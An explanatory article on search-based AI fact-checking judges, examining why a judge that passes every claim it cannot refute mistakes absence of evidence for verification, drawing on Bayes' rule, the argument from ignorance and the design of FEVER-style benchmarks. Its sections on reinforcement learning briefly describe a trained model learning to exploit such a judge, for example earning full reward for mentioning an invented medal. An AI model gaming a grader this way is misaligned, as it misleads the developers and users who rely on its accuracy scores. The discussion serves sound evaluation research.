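# Treating failure to find a refutation as verification in search-based judges

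## How a search-based judge reaches a verdict

A search-based judge is an AI system that decides whether a claim is true by running searches and reading the results. It is usually a large language model connected to a web search engine or to a stored collection of documents, such as a copy of Wikipedia. For many claims, the searches return nothing that settles the claim, and the verdict depends on a rule the designer chose in advance. Under one such rule, the judge passes every claim it could not refute.

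These judges come from automated fact-checking, which checks claims made by politicians or newspapers. AI developers now use them on their own models too. The hallucination figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety documentation for a ChatGPT release, come from a grading model with web access that looks for factual errors in the answers. A year earlier, for GPT-5, OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in an answer and check them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, marking each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI also used a second grader for GPT-5, and people who rechecked the claims it picked out agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that this second grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

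A judge's verdicts can also shape the model it grades. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure gives each of the model's outputs a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a search-based judge supplies the reward, the model can learn to produce whatever the judge passes by mistake. Slow checking was long an obstacle to training this way. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had to cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds before they could use such a judge in training.

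### From a text to a handful of passages

Most systems first split a text into separate claims, because a single verdict on a whole sentence can hide the fact that only part of it is true. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won a Nobel Prize in 1915" is right about her birthplace but wrong about the prize, since she won hers in 1903 and 1911. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) treats this splitting as the first of three stages, followed by evidence retrieval and the verdict. The usual unit is the "atomic" claim, a short statement containing one piece of information. *FActScore* (2023), an early method for scoring long answers, based its score on these claims.

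Splitting a text carelessly produces claims that no search could settle. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that FActScore's procedure had turned an actor's biography into claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", with no indication of who "he" was. A later system had extracted the claim that someone's grandfather assembled a television. Their own system, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that a search could plausibly confirm or refute, and uses the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns with names.

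The next step is to choose a search query for the claim "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1915". VeriScore sends the claim itself to Google and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. Other systems have a language model turn the claim into questions, such as "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize?", and search for those. In *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the judge has one tool for searching and another for opening a page. A second model summarises each opened page, and the judge works from the summary.

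Search engines rank pages by how well they match the query, so a highly ranked page can have no bearing on whether the claim is true. A search for Curie, Nobel and 1915 may well bring up pages about the mobile X-ray units she organised during the First World War. Song and colleagues had annotators mark whether each result supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The top result supported or contradicted the claim in 35.6% of cases, and the last result did so in 13.3%.

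The system then has to choose what the judge will read. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checker that records every step. Each search returns at most 40 candidate passages, and the judge reads at most eight. The paper's running example is the claim that the founder of the company Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last shares only the content word "France" with the claim, so a single query can easily miss it. A passage found by one search can also drop out later, because the program picks the eight again whenever new candidates arrive. A refutation on the web has no effect on the verdict if it never reaches the judge.

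### Searching again, or stopping

After reading the passages, the system either gives a verdict or runs another search, and the rule that determines which is its stopping rule. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the model answers if it is confident and otherwise writes another query, until it reaches a fixed limit (the query budget) and has to answer with whatever it has. The model uses what it learned in training alongside the retrieved text, so FIRE can rule on a famous person like Curie without searching. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to choose between answering and searching again, with a limit of 30 searches and page visits per claim.

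An agent's confidence is a rather weak guide to whether its evidence is complete. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a test of an agent built on FIRE's plan, using 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims, and 55 from ClimateCheck. The agent asked for a second round of retrieval on only 16 of the AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the ClimateCheck claims. It got 47.6% of the AVeriTeC verdicts right, against 38.1% for a single round of retrieval, but did slightly worse than the single round on ClimateCheck. The same model got 87.3% of the AVeriTeC verdicts right when given the benchmark's own evidence. So the agent stopped after one round on about three-quarters of the AVeriTeC claims, and most of its wrong verdicts on that benchmark were on claims it could have judged correctly with the right passages.

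### What counts as support and what counts as refutation

Retrieved text supports a claim if it establishes the claim, and refutes it if the two cannot both be true. A page stating that Curie received the chemistry prize in 1911 does not refute the claim about 1915, because she could have won again four years later, but a page stating that she won exactly twice, in 1903 and 1911, does. Designers give their judges much the same definitions. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) counts a claim as contradicted when the text directly supports an incompatible value or the claim's negation. Under the judge's prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026), support must cover every part of a claim, but contradicting one part is enough to refute the whole, provided that no other result supports that part.

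A search that finds neither support nor refutation is inconclusive. The matching verdict is "not enough information" (NEI), one of the three labels in FEVER, a widely used benchmark of claims about Wikipedia's contents. NEI describes the evidence at hand. Wang and colleagues state in their definition that it "does not imply the claim is false", and by the same reasoning it does not imply the claim is true.

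An NEI label is poor evidence that the web holds nothing on a subject, because a judge can return NEI even after reading the decisive text. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their system had labelled NEI although the benchmark gave a definite answer. For 33 of them, the complete evidence was among the passages the judge had read. The judge itself returned NEI for 15 of these. For the other 18 it reached a verdict, which an automatic consistency check then changed to NEI. In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The consistency check found no supporting passage for that verdict and replaced it with NEI.

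If a text contains several claims, the system's last step is to combine their verdicts. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) labels the whole text false if any claim is false, and unverifiable if none is false but at least one is unverifiable. It would label the sentence about Curie false. VeriScore uses the share of supported claims, which is one half for this sentence.

### Two kinds of judge

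Many uses of a judge don't allow "undecided" as a verdict. An accuracy score has to count each undecided claim as either right or wrong, and a reward has to be a number. A designer can force a verdict in two ways. A support-required judge passes a claim only if it found support. A contradiction-only judge passes every claim for which it found no refutation. The two give the same verdict when the search finds only support or only refutation. When it finds neither, the support-required judge always fails the claim and the contradiction-only judge always passes it.

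Three example claims show the difference. The first is the false claim that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1915. The second is that Ruth Ellery was deputy clerk of her town council in 1962. Ellery is an invented name, but suppose that the claim is true and its only record is a minute book in the council's basement. The third is that the chemist Ansel Corvane won the Halvern Medal, though neither the chemist nor the medal has ever existed. Suppose also that searches on Ellery and Corvane return nothing relevant.

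| Claim | In fact | Search finds | Support-required judge | Contradiction-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1915 | False | Refutation | Fails it (correct) | Fails it (correct) |
| Ellery was deputy clerk in 1962 | True | Nothing relevant | Fails it (wrong) | Passes it (correct) |
| Corvane won the Halvern Medal | Fabricated | Nothing relevant | Fails it (correct) | Passes it (wrong) |

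Both judges get the Curie claim right, because so much has been written about her that a refutation is easy to find. Each gets one of the other two claims wrong. The searches on Ellery and Corvane both came back empty, so any rule based only on the search results must treat the two claims alike. A judge allowed to answer NEI (not enough information) could give that answer for both claims and be right about the evidence each time.

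The contradiction-only judge goes wrong on Corvane by recording "no refutation found" as "true", when the search did nothing to establish that the claim is true. Users of a support-required judge can make the opposite mistake by taking "no support found" to mean "false", but this is easier to avoid because "unsupported" accurately describes a failed claim. *FActScore* explicitly states that its scores measure whether a chosen source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true everywhere and for everyone.

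Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from language models' answers with search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and both supported and contradicted some part of 7 more. The remaining 128, or 40%, were inconclusive because some part of the claim was neither supported nor contradicted. A judge that requires support would pass only the 176 supported claims, or 55%. A judge that rejects a claim only when the results contradict some part of it would also pass the 128 inconclusive ones, for a total of 304, or 95%. The choice of how to treat inconclusive searches can therefore change a model's apparent accuracy by 40 percentage points, even with the same answers and search results. The annotators did not establish how many of the 128 claims were true, so we can't tell from these figures which judge comes closer to the truth.

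VeriScore is a support-required judge. After seeing how rarely the results contradicted a claim outright, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" category. By contrast, the judge in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's whole answer with retrieved web documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one. The paper defines a correct answer as one in which the evidence supports all the information, but uses the absence of contradictions as a proxy. Under the judge's instructions, an answer containing information missing from the documents still gets the full score, as long as nothing in the documents contradicts it. The team discarded training prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents, which removes the emptiest searches, but three documents on chemistry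 prizes may contain nothing that conflicts with an invented medal. An answer that mentioned Corvane's Halvern Medal and was otherwise accurate would then earn the full reward, with the prescribed explanation "No contradiction found."

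## When a failed search for a refutation is evidence that a claim is true

A contradiction-only judge treats its failure to refute a claim as evidence that the claim is true. Sometimes this is good evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a refutation if the claim were false. We can calculate that strength with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

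The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 (even odds), and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use this form of the rule, which for a search result reads:

odds after the search = odds before the search × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

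The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

### Finding no refutation and finding nothing

A simple model describes a search by its confirmation rate s, the probability that it finds support if the claim is true, and its refutation rate d, the probability that it finds a refutation if the claim is false. Otherwise, the search finds nothing. For now, the model excludes searches that find support for a false claim or a refutation of a true one.

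In this model, the search never refutes a true claim and refutes a false one with probability d. Finding no refutation therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/(1 − d), which is a tenfold increase if d is 0.90 but an increase of only about 2% if d is 0.02.

This multiplier is never below 1, so finding no refutation never counts against a claim if that is all the judge knows about the search. But the judge also knows whether the search found support. If it found neither support nor a refutation, the right multiplier is (1 − s)/(1 − d), because the search finds nothing with probability 1 − s if the claim is true and 1 − d if it is false. When s is greater than d, this multiplier is below 1, and the empty search is evidence against the claim.

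The table applies both formulas to claims that start at even odds. The values of s and d are illustrative.

| Subject of the claim | s | d | Probability of truth if no refutation was found | Probability of truth if nothing was found either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Obscure | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.48 |

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims about well-documented subjects. Its searches find support for 950 of the true claims and refute 900 of the false ones, which leaves 50 true and 100 false claims with no evidence either way. A contradiction-only judge passes 1,100 claims, of which 1,000 (91%) are true. A support-required judge would also pass 950 of those true claims. The contradiction-only rule adds only the 150 claims with no evidence either way, and two-thirds of those are false.

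On obscure subjects, the searches support 100 of the 1,000 true claims and refute 20 of the 1,000 false ones. The judge then passes 1,980 of the 2,000 claims, and about half of those are false, nearly the same share as before the searches.

An empty search can sometimes support a claim. If s were 0.90 and d were 0.95, the reverse of the usual pattern, the probability that the claim is true after an empty search on a well-documented subject would be 0.67 instead of 0.33. Both rates are high in either case, so empty searches are rare, and what they mean depends on which of two small numbers, 1 − s and 1 − d, is larger. A designer who has only a rough idea of s and d can't tell whether an empty search supports the claim or counts against it.

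For some claims, such as the claim that nobody died on a particular airline flight, d is clearly larger than s. Newspapers would report a death, but few would report an ordinary landing. With s at 0.30 and d at 0.95, an empty search raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.93. The contradiction-only rule suits claims like this one, which would leave far more traces if false than if true.

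### Prior odds and mistaken refutations

Both formulas multiply the odds that the claim had before the search, so the same search can leave two claims with very different probabilities. If a language model is right about obscure subjects 90% of the time, a claim it makes about one has a 0.902 probability of being true after it survives the search. If the model is right only 20% of the time, that probability is 0.203. In both cases, the judge's accuracy on the claims it passes is almost exactly the model's own accuracy. A test set of mostly true claims can therefore make a contradiction-only judge look reliable even if its searches are useless.

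Failing to find a refutation can make an initially unlikely claim probable, but only if the search's refutation rate, d, is very high. Raising a claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.95 requires a d of about 0.95, and raising it from 0.20 to 0.95 requires a d of about 0.99.

Real searches also produce mistaken refutations. A judge checking the true claim that Ruth Ellery was deputy clerk in 1962 might find a page about another Ruth Ellery, who spent that year abroad, and take it as a refutation. If a search produces a mistaken refutation of a true claim with probability f, then finding no refutation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − f)/(1 − d). Misleading support for a false claim doesn't change this formula, which depends only on whether the search finds a refutation.

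An f of 0.03 makes little difference on well-documented subjects, where the probability that a claim is true after a failed search falls from 0.909 to 0.907. On obscure subjects, it makes f greater than d, so a failed search slightly lowers the probability that the claim is true, from 0.500 to 0.497. Among 1,000 true and 1,000 false obscure claims, the judge would "refute" 30 true ones and 20 false ones, so most of the claims it rejected would be true.

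### The argument from ignorance

Philosophers have long argued about the argument from ignorance, in which someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. The name goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century. Logic textbooks have usually classed the argument as a fallacy, and a standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

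The philosopher Douglas Walton objected that some arguments of this form are good. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, sets out Walton's version with its hidden second premise: I have no evidence for the claim; if it were true, I would have evidence for it; so it is false. For a contradiction-only judge, the matching premise is "if this claim were false, I would have found a refutation". If that premise is true, a failed search shows that the claim is true. In the simple model, the premise means that d = 1.

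Few searches are that good, so we need to ask how strongly a weaker premise supports the conclusion. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, used probabilities to measure that support. On their account, the textbook examples of the argument from ignorance are weak, but not because of their form. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the approach to other traditional fallacies, such as begging the question, and argued that the strength of each depends on its content.

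*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) uses a drug test as its main example. It compares "this drug is toxic because a toxic effect was observed" with "this drug is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed". The formula for the second argument is the one given above for a judge that finds no refutation, where d is the test's sensitivity (its chance of revealing a toxic drug) and f is its false positive rate. The paper also shows that, starting from even odds, seeing a toxic effect is more convincing than seeing none if the false positive rate is lower than the miss rate and the test is better than chance. Most searches for refutations probably meet this condition, since a judge misses real refutations more often than it reports false ones. In those searches, finding a refutation should change the judge's confidence more than finding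 none.

The drug example infers "not toxic" from "no evidence of toxicity". The contradiction-only judge instead infers that a claim is true from a lack of evidence against it, as in the argument from "no evidence against ghosts" to "ghosts exist". Hahn and colleagues address this difference with an example in which the second kind of inference can also support its conclusion. You ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If nobody has answered the invitation yet, you learn nothing from the reply. If everybody has answered, Smith must be coming. In between, your confidence should grow with the share of colleagues who have answered. Hahn and colleagues call this share the degree of "epistemic closure", meaning how complete the organiser's records are.

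The picnic example also shows why the two formulas differ. If half the staff have answered, people who are coming and people who aren't are equally likely to answer, and the initial probability that Smith is coming is one half, then learning that he hasn't said he's not coming raises that probability to two-thirds, because he may have said yes. Learning that he hasn't answered lowers it back to one half. A contradiction-only judge that has read its search results is like someone who knows that Smith hasn't answered but still reasons only from the fact that he hasn't said no.

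To test how people treat such arguments, Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to rate examples about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Arguments in the ghost pattern scored 3.36 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, so the students found them weak but not worthless. The library argument in this pattern, "The catalogue doesn't say the book is missing, so it is on the shelf", scored 6.16, compared with 4.0 for "the catalogue doesn't say the book is on the shelf, so it is missing". These ratings show what people find convincing, not what is sound, but they fit the view that the source matters more than the form of the argument.

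Some philosophers explain the fallacy differently, as an attempt to shift the burden of proof. Someone who claims that ghosts exist should give reasons, and demanding a disproof shifts that work to the listener. Hahn and colleagues reply that this explanation assumes what it should explain. When a failed search is good evidence, citing it does give a reason. For ghosts, a failed search gives almost no reason, because our methods of detecting them are poor and their existence was improbable to begin with.

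Some arguments from ignorance may also be good for reasons unrelated to evidence. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some are cogent even when the unproven claim, if true, might not have become known. The presumption of innocence may be an example. A court acquits a defendant whose guilt the prosecution failed to prove, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. A designer could similarly defend a contradiction-only judge by arguing that wrongly accusing a writer of error does more harm than letting an error through. That may be a reasonable policy for some uses, but it supports the verdict "not refuted" and gives no reason to record the claim as true.

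### Absence of evidence

Stephens argues that absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence, contrary to the popular saying. If tracks in the snow near a cabin are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, then looking and finding no tracks must make a visit less probable. The argument works for any prior probability short of certainty, but it does not determine how much the probability falls.

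Stephens attaches conditions that matter for a judge. Someone has to look, because a person who never checks the snow will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. When a system such as FIRE rules on a claim without searching, the lack of a refutation from the web is not evidence. The reasoner must also use everything else they know. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, unmarked snow is not evidence about whether a bear came. Likewise, a judge whose search found no support for a claim cannot rely on the missing refutation alone.

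The philosopher Elliott Sober reached a similar conclusion in 2009 and explained why the saying survives. The absence of evidence is strong evidence when the evidence would probably have turned up, but when it probably would not have, the absence matters so little that ignoring it does little harm. The obscure claim in the table is an example of the second case, since the failed search raises its probability only from 0.500 to 0.505. That is, strictly speaking, evidence for the claim, but a judge that turns it into a verdict of "true" makes a much bigger mistake than one that ignores it.

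### Whether a refutation would have reached the judge

People reason every day as if they had searched for something and failed to find it, even when they never searched. Someone in Manhattan who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States will dismiss it, because they would already have heard the news if it were true. The usual name for this reasoning comes from the title of a 2011 article by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. Goldberg calls the resulting beliefs coverage-supported, because they depend on how well some source covers the subject.

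*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a paper in *Episteme*, lists five conditions that Goldberg says such a belief must meet to count as knowledge. Some source must tend to report on such matters. That source must reliably uncover and publish them. Enough time must have passed for a report to appear. The person must not have encountered a report. Finally, the person must be in a position where a report would have reached them had there been one.

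For a search-based judge, most of these conditions are factors of d. Somebody must have published text that conflicts with the false claim, the search must retrieve it, and the judge must recognise it as a refutation. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, d is about 0.90. If the probability that anyone has published such text is only 0.03, d can't exceed 0.03, however good the search engine and judge are. Repeating the search can improve retrieval, but it doesn't make it more likely that such text exists.

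A single source also covers some subjects better than others. The *Episteme* paper gives the example of a white factory worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers in a colleague's neighbourhood for no good reason. He rejects this because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press* if it were true. In the example the claim is true, and racial injustice kept it out of the news he relies on. The same newspaper might have been an excellent source on whether a sports team had moved. Likewise, a designer who measures a judge's refutation rate on claims about celebrities and national politics learns little about its rate on claims about town councils.

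*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) describes the kind of source for which inferring from a lack of evidence is reliable. For a high proportion of claims in some area, a person who relies on the source has evidence for a claim if and only if it is true. Lacking good evidence for a claim is then good evidence that it is false. In the simple model, such a source would have both s and d close to 1. A search that found neither support nor refutation would be so unusual that the designer should first suspect a fault in the search.

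Someone still has to decide when there has been enough inquiry. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) treats Goldberg's coverage as a special case of Walton's view that the norms of a discussion determine when an argument may close. A judge's stopping rule plays the same role and can end the inquiry at any point, but stopping does not increase d.

When a page doesn't mention something, the judge should also consider who wrote the page. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) studied this with a reference letter for a student applying to read mathematics. The letter said only that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. Readers who believed that his maths teacher had written it rated him lower afterwards, since a teacher would have mentioned any talent for maths. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect.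 More generally, the paper says that an omission counts against a claim if it is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A full-length biography of a chemist that doesn't mention the Halvern Medal is therefore evidence that the chemist never won it, while a local newspaper article that mentions the chemist only in passing is not, so a judge that labels both pages "nothing relevant" loses evidence.

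What a source's silence implies depends on its motives as well as its knowledge. In one experiment by Young and colleagues, 325 people read about politicians who ignored a question on the effects of a tax reform. When a politician with a reason to say "yes" stayed silent, readers inferred that the answer was probably "no", and more strongly for the finance minister than for a junior member of parliament. Companies leave lawsuits off their own websites for similar reasons. If the claim is that a company has never faced a lawsuit, a judge that searches mainly the company's website will find no refutation, whether or not the claim is true.

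### Corroboration and severe tests

The contradiction-only rule can also look like good scientific practice. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no number of observations can prove a universal law such as "all swans are white", but a single black swan refutes it. He concluded that scientists should try to refute their theories, and he called a theory that survives serious attempts "corroborated".

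Popper's account gives the judge limited help. He asked for tests that a false theory would be likely to fail, and a search with a refutation rate of 0.02 is not such a test. He also denied that corroboration makes a theory probable, and held only that a corroborated theory is worth keeping for now. His argument concerned universal laws, which nobody can confirm by checking every case. But if Ansel Corvane won the Halvern Medal, one page from the awarding body could establish it, so the lack of support for that claim matters in a way that it would not for a law of nature.

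Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made the demand for serious tests more exact in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). She holds that a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. For a judge that looks only for refutations, the severity of the test is d, which is 0.90 for the well-documented subject and 0.02 for the obscure one.

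Mayo's approach and the Bayesian one differ on whether to use prior probabilities. Severity describes the test and does not use a prior, so a severity of 0.90 does not mean that the claim is 90% likely to be true. By Bayes' rule, a claim with a prior probability of 0.20 that survives such a test has a probability of 0.71. Mayo would object to assigning that prior, and for many scientific theories the objection is strong, since it is hard to justify any particular number. The objection is weaker for a judge that checks thousands of similar claims from one model, because a designer can check a sample by hand and measure how often the model is right. The dispute makes no practical difference for obscure claims, because a test with a severity of 0.02 gives almost no reason to accept a claim that survives it.

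### Negation as failure

Computer scientists built a similar inference into their programs in the 1970s. Under a rule called negation as failure, a program that tries every way of proving a statement and fails concludes that the statement is false. The programming language Prolog uses this rule. A program that holds the timetable of the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle can answer "no" when asked whether the train stops at Hatfield, because Hatfield is not among the listed stops.

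Keith Clark showed in 1978 that negation as failure is correct if one reads "if" in the program's statements as "if and only if". For example, "the train stops at a station if the timetable lists it" then means that the train stops at the listed stations and nowhere else. In the same year, Raymond Reiter gave a general form of this idea, the closed-world assumption, under which whatever the database does not imply is false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be either true or false. The closed-world assumption is sensible for a timetable, because the railway means to list every stop, but poor for the web, where most facts about most people never appear.

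A contradiction-only judge applies negation as failure to the claim's negation. When it can't prove the statement "this claim is false", it treats that statement as untrue and passes the claim. This resembles the rule of classical logic that "not not-p" implies p, but, as Hahn and colleagues point out, a source that doesn't contain "not p" may not mention p at all. "I didn't say you were rude" is true whether the speaker called you polite or never mentioned your manners.

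The judge's version of the rule is correct only if the documents contain a refutation of every false claim, and no collection of documents comes close to that. Complete lists of winners, employees or railway stops can each refute many false claims at once. For example, a full list of Nobel laureates refutes the claim that Marie Curie won in 1915. But the Halvern Medal does not exist, so there is no list of its winners to check, and people don't publish corrections to claims that nobody has made yet.

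Searches on "Ansel Corvane won the Halvern Medal" and "Ansel Corvane never won the Halvern Medal" both come back empty, so a contradiction-only judge passes both. Under Bayes' rule, an empty search can't favor both statements. Support for one is a refutation of the other, so switching between them swaps s and d and inverts the likelihood ratio. With the obscure-subject figures and even prior odds, the empty search leaves the first statement with a probability of 0.48 and the second with 0.52. A judge working under the open-world assumption would leave both undecided.

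## What "not enough information" means and how benchmarks build it

A judge that leaves both statements about Ansel Corvane undecided gives the verdict "not enough information" (NEI). Developers train and test judges on benchmarks, which are collections of claims with agreed labels. What a judge learns to treat as NEI therefore depends on how a benchmark's makers chose the NEI claims and what text they attached to them.

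### The three verdicts in FEVER

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the three verdicts that many later benchmarks use: supported, refuted and not enough information (NEI). Annotators wrote 185,445 short claims from sentences in the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages. They restated single facts and then altered many of them, for example by negating a claim or replacing one name with another. Annotators then labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it came from. If they chose "supported" or "refuted", they also recorded the sentences they based the verdict on.

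Under the guideline, annotators had to set aside their own knowledge and decide whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to believe it was false.

Thorne and colleagues used the label "not enough information" (NEI) for claims that were too general or too specific for any amount of information in Wikipedia to support or refute. Because the label depends only on Wikipedia, a claim can be NEI even if another public source would settle it. They avoided the labels "true" and "false" for that reason.

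FEVER annotators began with the introductions to the Wikipedia page about the claim's subject and the pages it linked to. They could add other pages, but were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. An NEI label therefore usually means that one person briefly searched a small part of Wikipedia and found nothing decisive.

These short searches missed evidence. Expert annotators searched the whole of Wikipedia for 1% of the claims, with no suggested time limit, and the ordinary annotators had found 72% of the evidence that the experts found. Volunteers found more after a competition on the dataset, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). They checked evidence that the competing systems had retrieved for 618 claims, and concluded that 87 claims labelled NEI should have been labelled supported (44)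 or refuted (43). The organisers drew the 618 from claims that at least one system had got wrong, so the sample probably overstates how often FEVER's NEI labels are mistaken. But the nearly even split is a good reason not to read NEI as a hint that a claim is true or false.

### A label for a claim and its evidence

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) treats "not enough information" (NEI) as a property of the pair (c, E), where c is the claim and E is the set of evidence. The right label can change when E changes, even if the claim's truth does not. For example, the true claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw is NEI if E contains only a list of Nobel laureates, and supported if E also contains a biography that names her birthplace.

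The right label can depend on how the judge searches. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of searching the web for evidence on the same 20 claims from AVeriTeC, the benchmark of real-world claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 claims, searching with questions written by a language model for 9, and searching with the annotators' questions for 16. A judge that searched only for the claim should have returned NEI for 14 of the 20, although the web had complete evidence for most of those.

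### Where "refuted" ends and NEI begins

FEVER includes the claim "Shakira is Canadian", and Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues recommended labeling the claim "not enough information" (NEI), because a person can hold two citizenships. To call it refuted, they wanted more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. Their annotators likewise did not treat a page calling someone an actor as refuting the claim that he was a lawyer, or a list of someone's films as refuting the claim that she appeared in another one. The standard is defensible, but it lowers the refutation rate even for famous people, because few pages explicitly deny things that nobody believes.

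*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) considers NEI a strained verdict for the claim about Shakira. Its benchmark has 87,026 claims, with evidence from whole Wikipedia articles, including tables. It also asked annotators, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" If they answered yes, the claim counted as refuted, as the claim about Shakira did. The paper acknowledges that the answer depends partly on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia page to mention. This is the previous section's reasoning about coverage, that a long article about a singer would probably mention a second nationality.

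Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, drew the line in more detail. They collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, and annotators recorded the evidence as questions and answers. Many of those organisations rate a claim false when nobody has produced evidence for it. AVeriTeC's annotators had to use "not enough evidence", the benchmark's name for NEI, in such cases. They could still choose "refuted" if the evidence made a claim extremely unlikely, and the guidelines include several examples:

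- **Shakira is Canadian.** Annotators may choose "refuted", because so much has been written about her that a Canadian connection would have shown up.
- **India's government has announced an internet shutdown.** If the government's regular announcements were available and this one was missing, the label would be "refuted". The annotator could find no official channel in English, so the label is NEI.
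- **An invented person said an invented sentence.** The label is NEI, because there are no records of the person in which the quotation should have appeared.
- **Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence.** The annotator found no earlier curfew, but the records of one might not be online, so the label is NEI.

In the simple model, the annotators could treat missing support as a refutation only when the confirmation rate s was close to 1. In the Kenyan example, the search was instead for evidence that would refute the claim, namely an earlier curfew. A contradiction-only judge would pass the claim because it found no such curfew. The labelling rules of AVeriTeC, FEVER and FEVEROUS do not allow this, because they require positive evidence for "supported".

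AVeriTeC has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which sources disagree, and claims that are technically true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed. Separating these from NEI is useful because when sources disagree, the judge has usually found at least one apparent refutation. That gives even a contradiction-only judge a reason to fail the claim, which it doesn't have with NEI.

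| | FEVER | FEVEROUS | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Introductions of Wikipedia pages | Whole Wikipedia articles, including tables | The web |
| Undecided labels | NEI | NEI | NEI; conflicting evidence |
| Share of claims that are NEI | 26% | 5% | 4–12%, depending on the set |
| Evidence stored with NEI claims | None | The most relevant passages found | Questions, with any answers found |
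| "Shakira is Canadian" | NEI | Refuted | Refuted |

### Inventing evidence for NEI claims

FEVER has no evidence for its NEI claims because the annotators recorded only sentences that settled a claim. This causes a problem in training, because a model that learns to label claims from evidence needs text to go with the NEI claims too.

Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of filling in the missing evidence for "not enough information" claims. They attached either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that best matched the claim's wording. When they supplied the correct evidence for supported and refuted claims, their better model labelled 88.0% of claims correctly after training with random sentences and 80.8% after training with matching pages. When the system had to find its own evidence, training with matching pages did better, at 32.6% against 23.5%,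 counting "supported" and "refuted" as correct only if the system also found the right evidence. Without that condition, the figures were 52.1% and 50.4%.

The reversal happened because the training method that looked better under ideal conditions used random sentences as NEI examples, and these had nothing to do with their claims. The model learned to spot irrelevant text rather than insufficient text. Search results are rarely so unrelated to the claim, so the model labelled many related but uninformative sentences "supported" or "refuted".

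Aly and colleagues avoided this in FEVEROUS by having annotators record the most relevant passages they could find for NEI claims too, so a model can't identify the label from missing or irrelevant evidence. But only 4,242 of their claims are NEI, which gives a model few examples to learn from.

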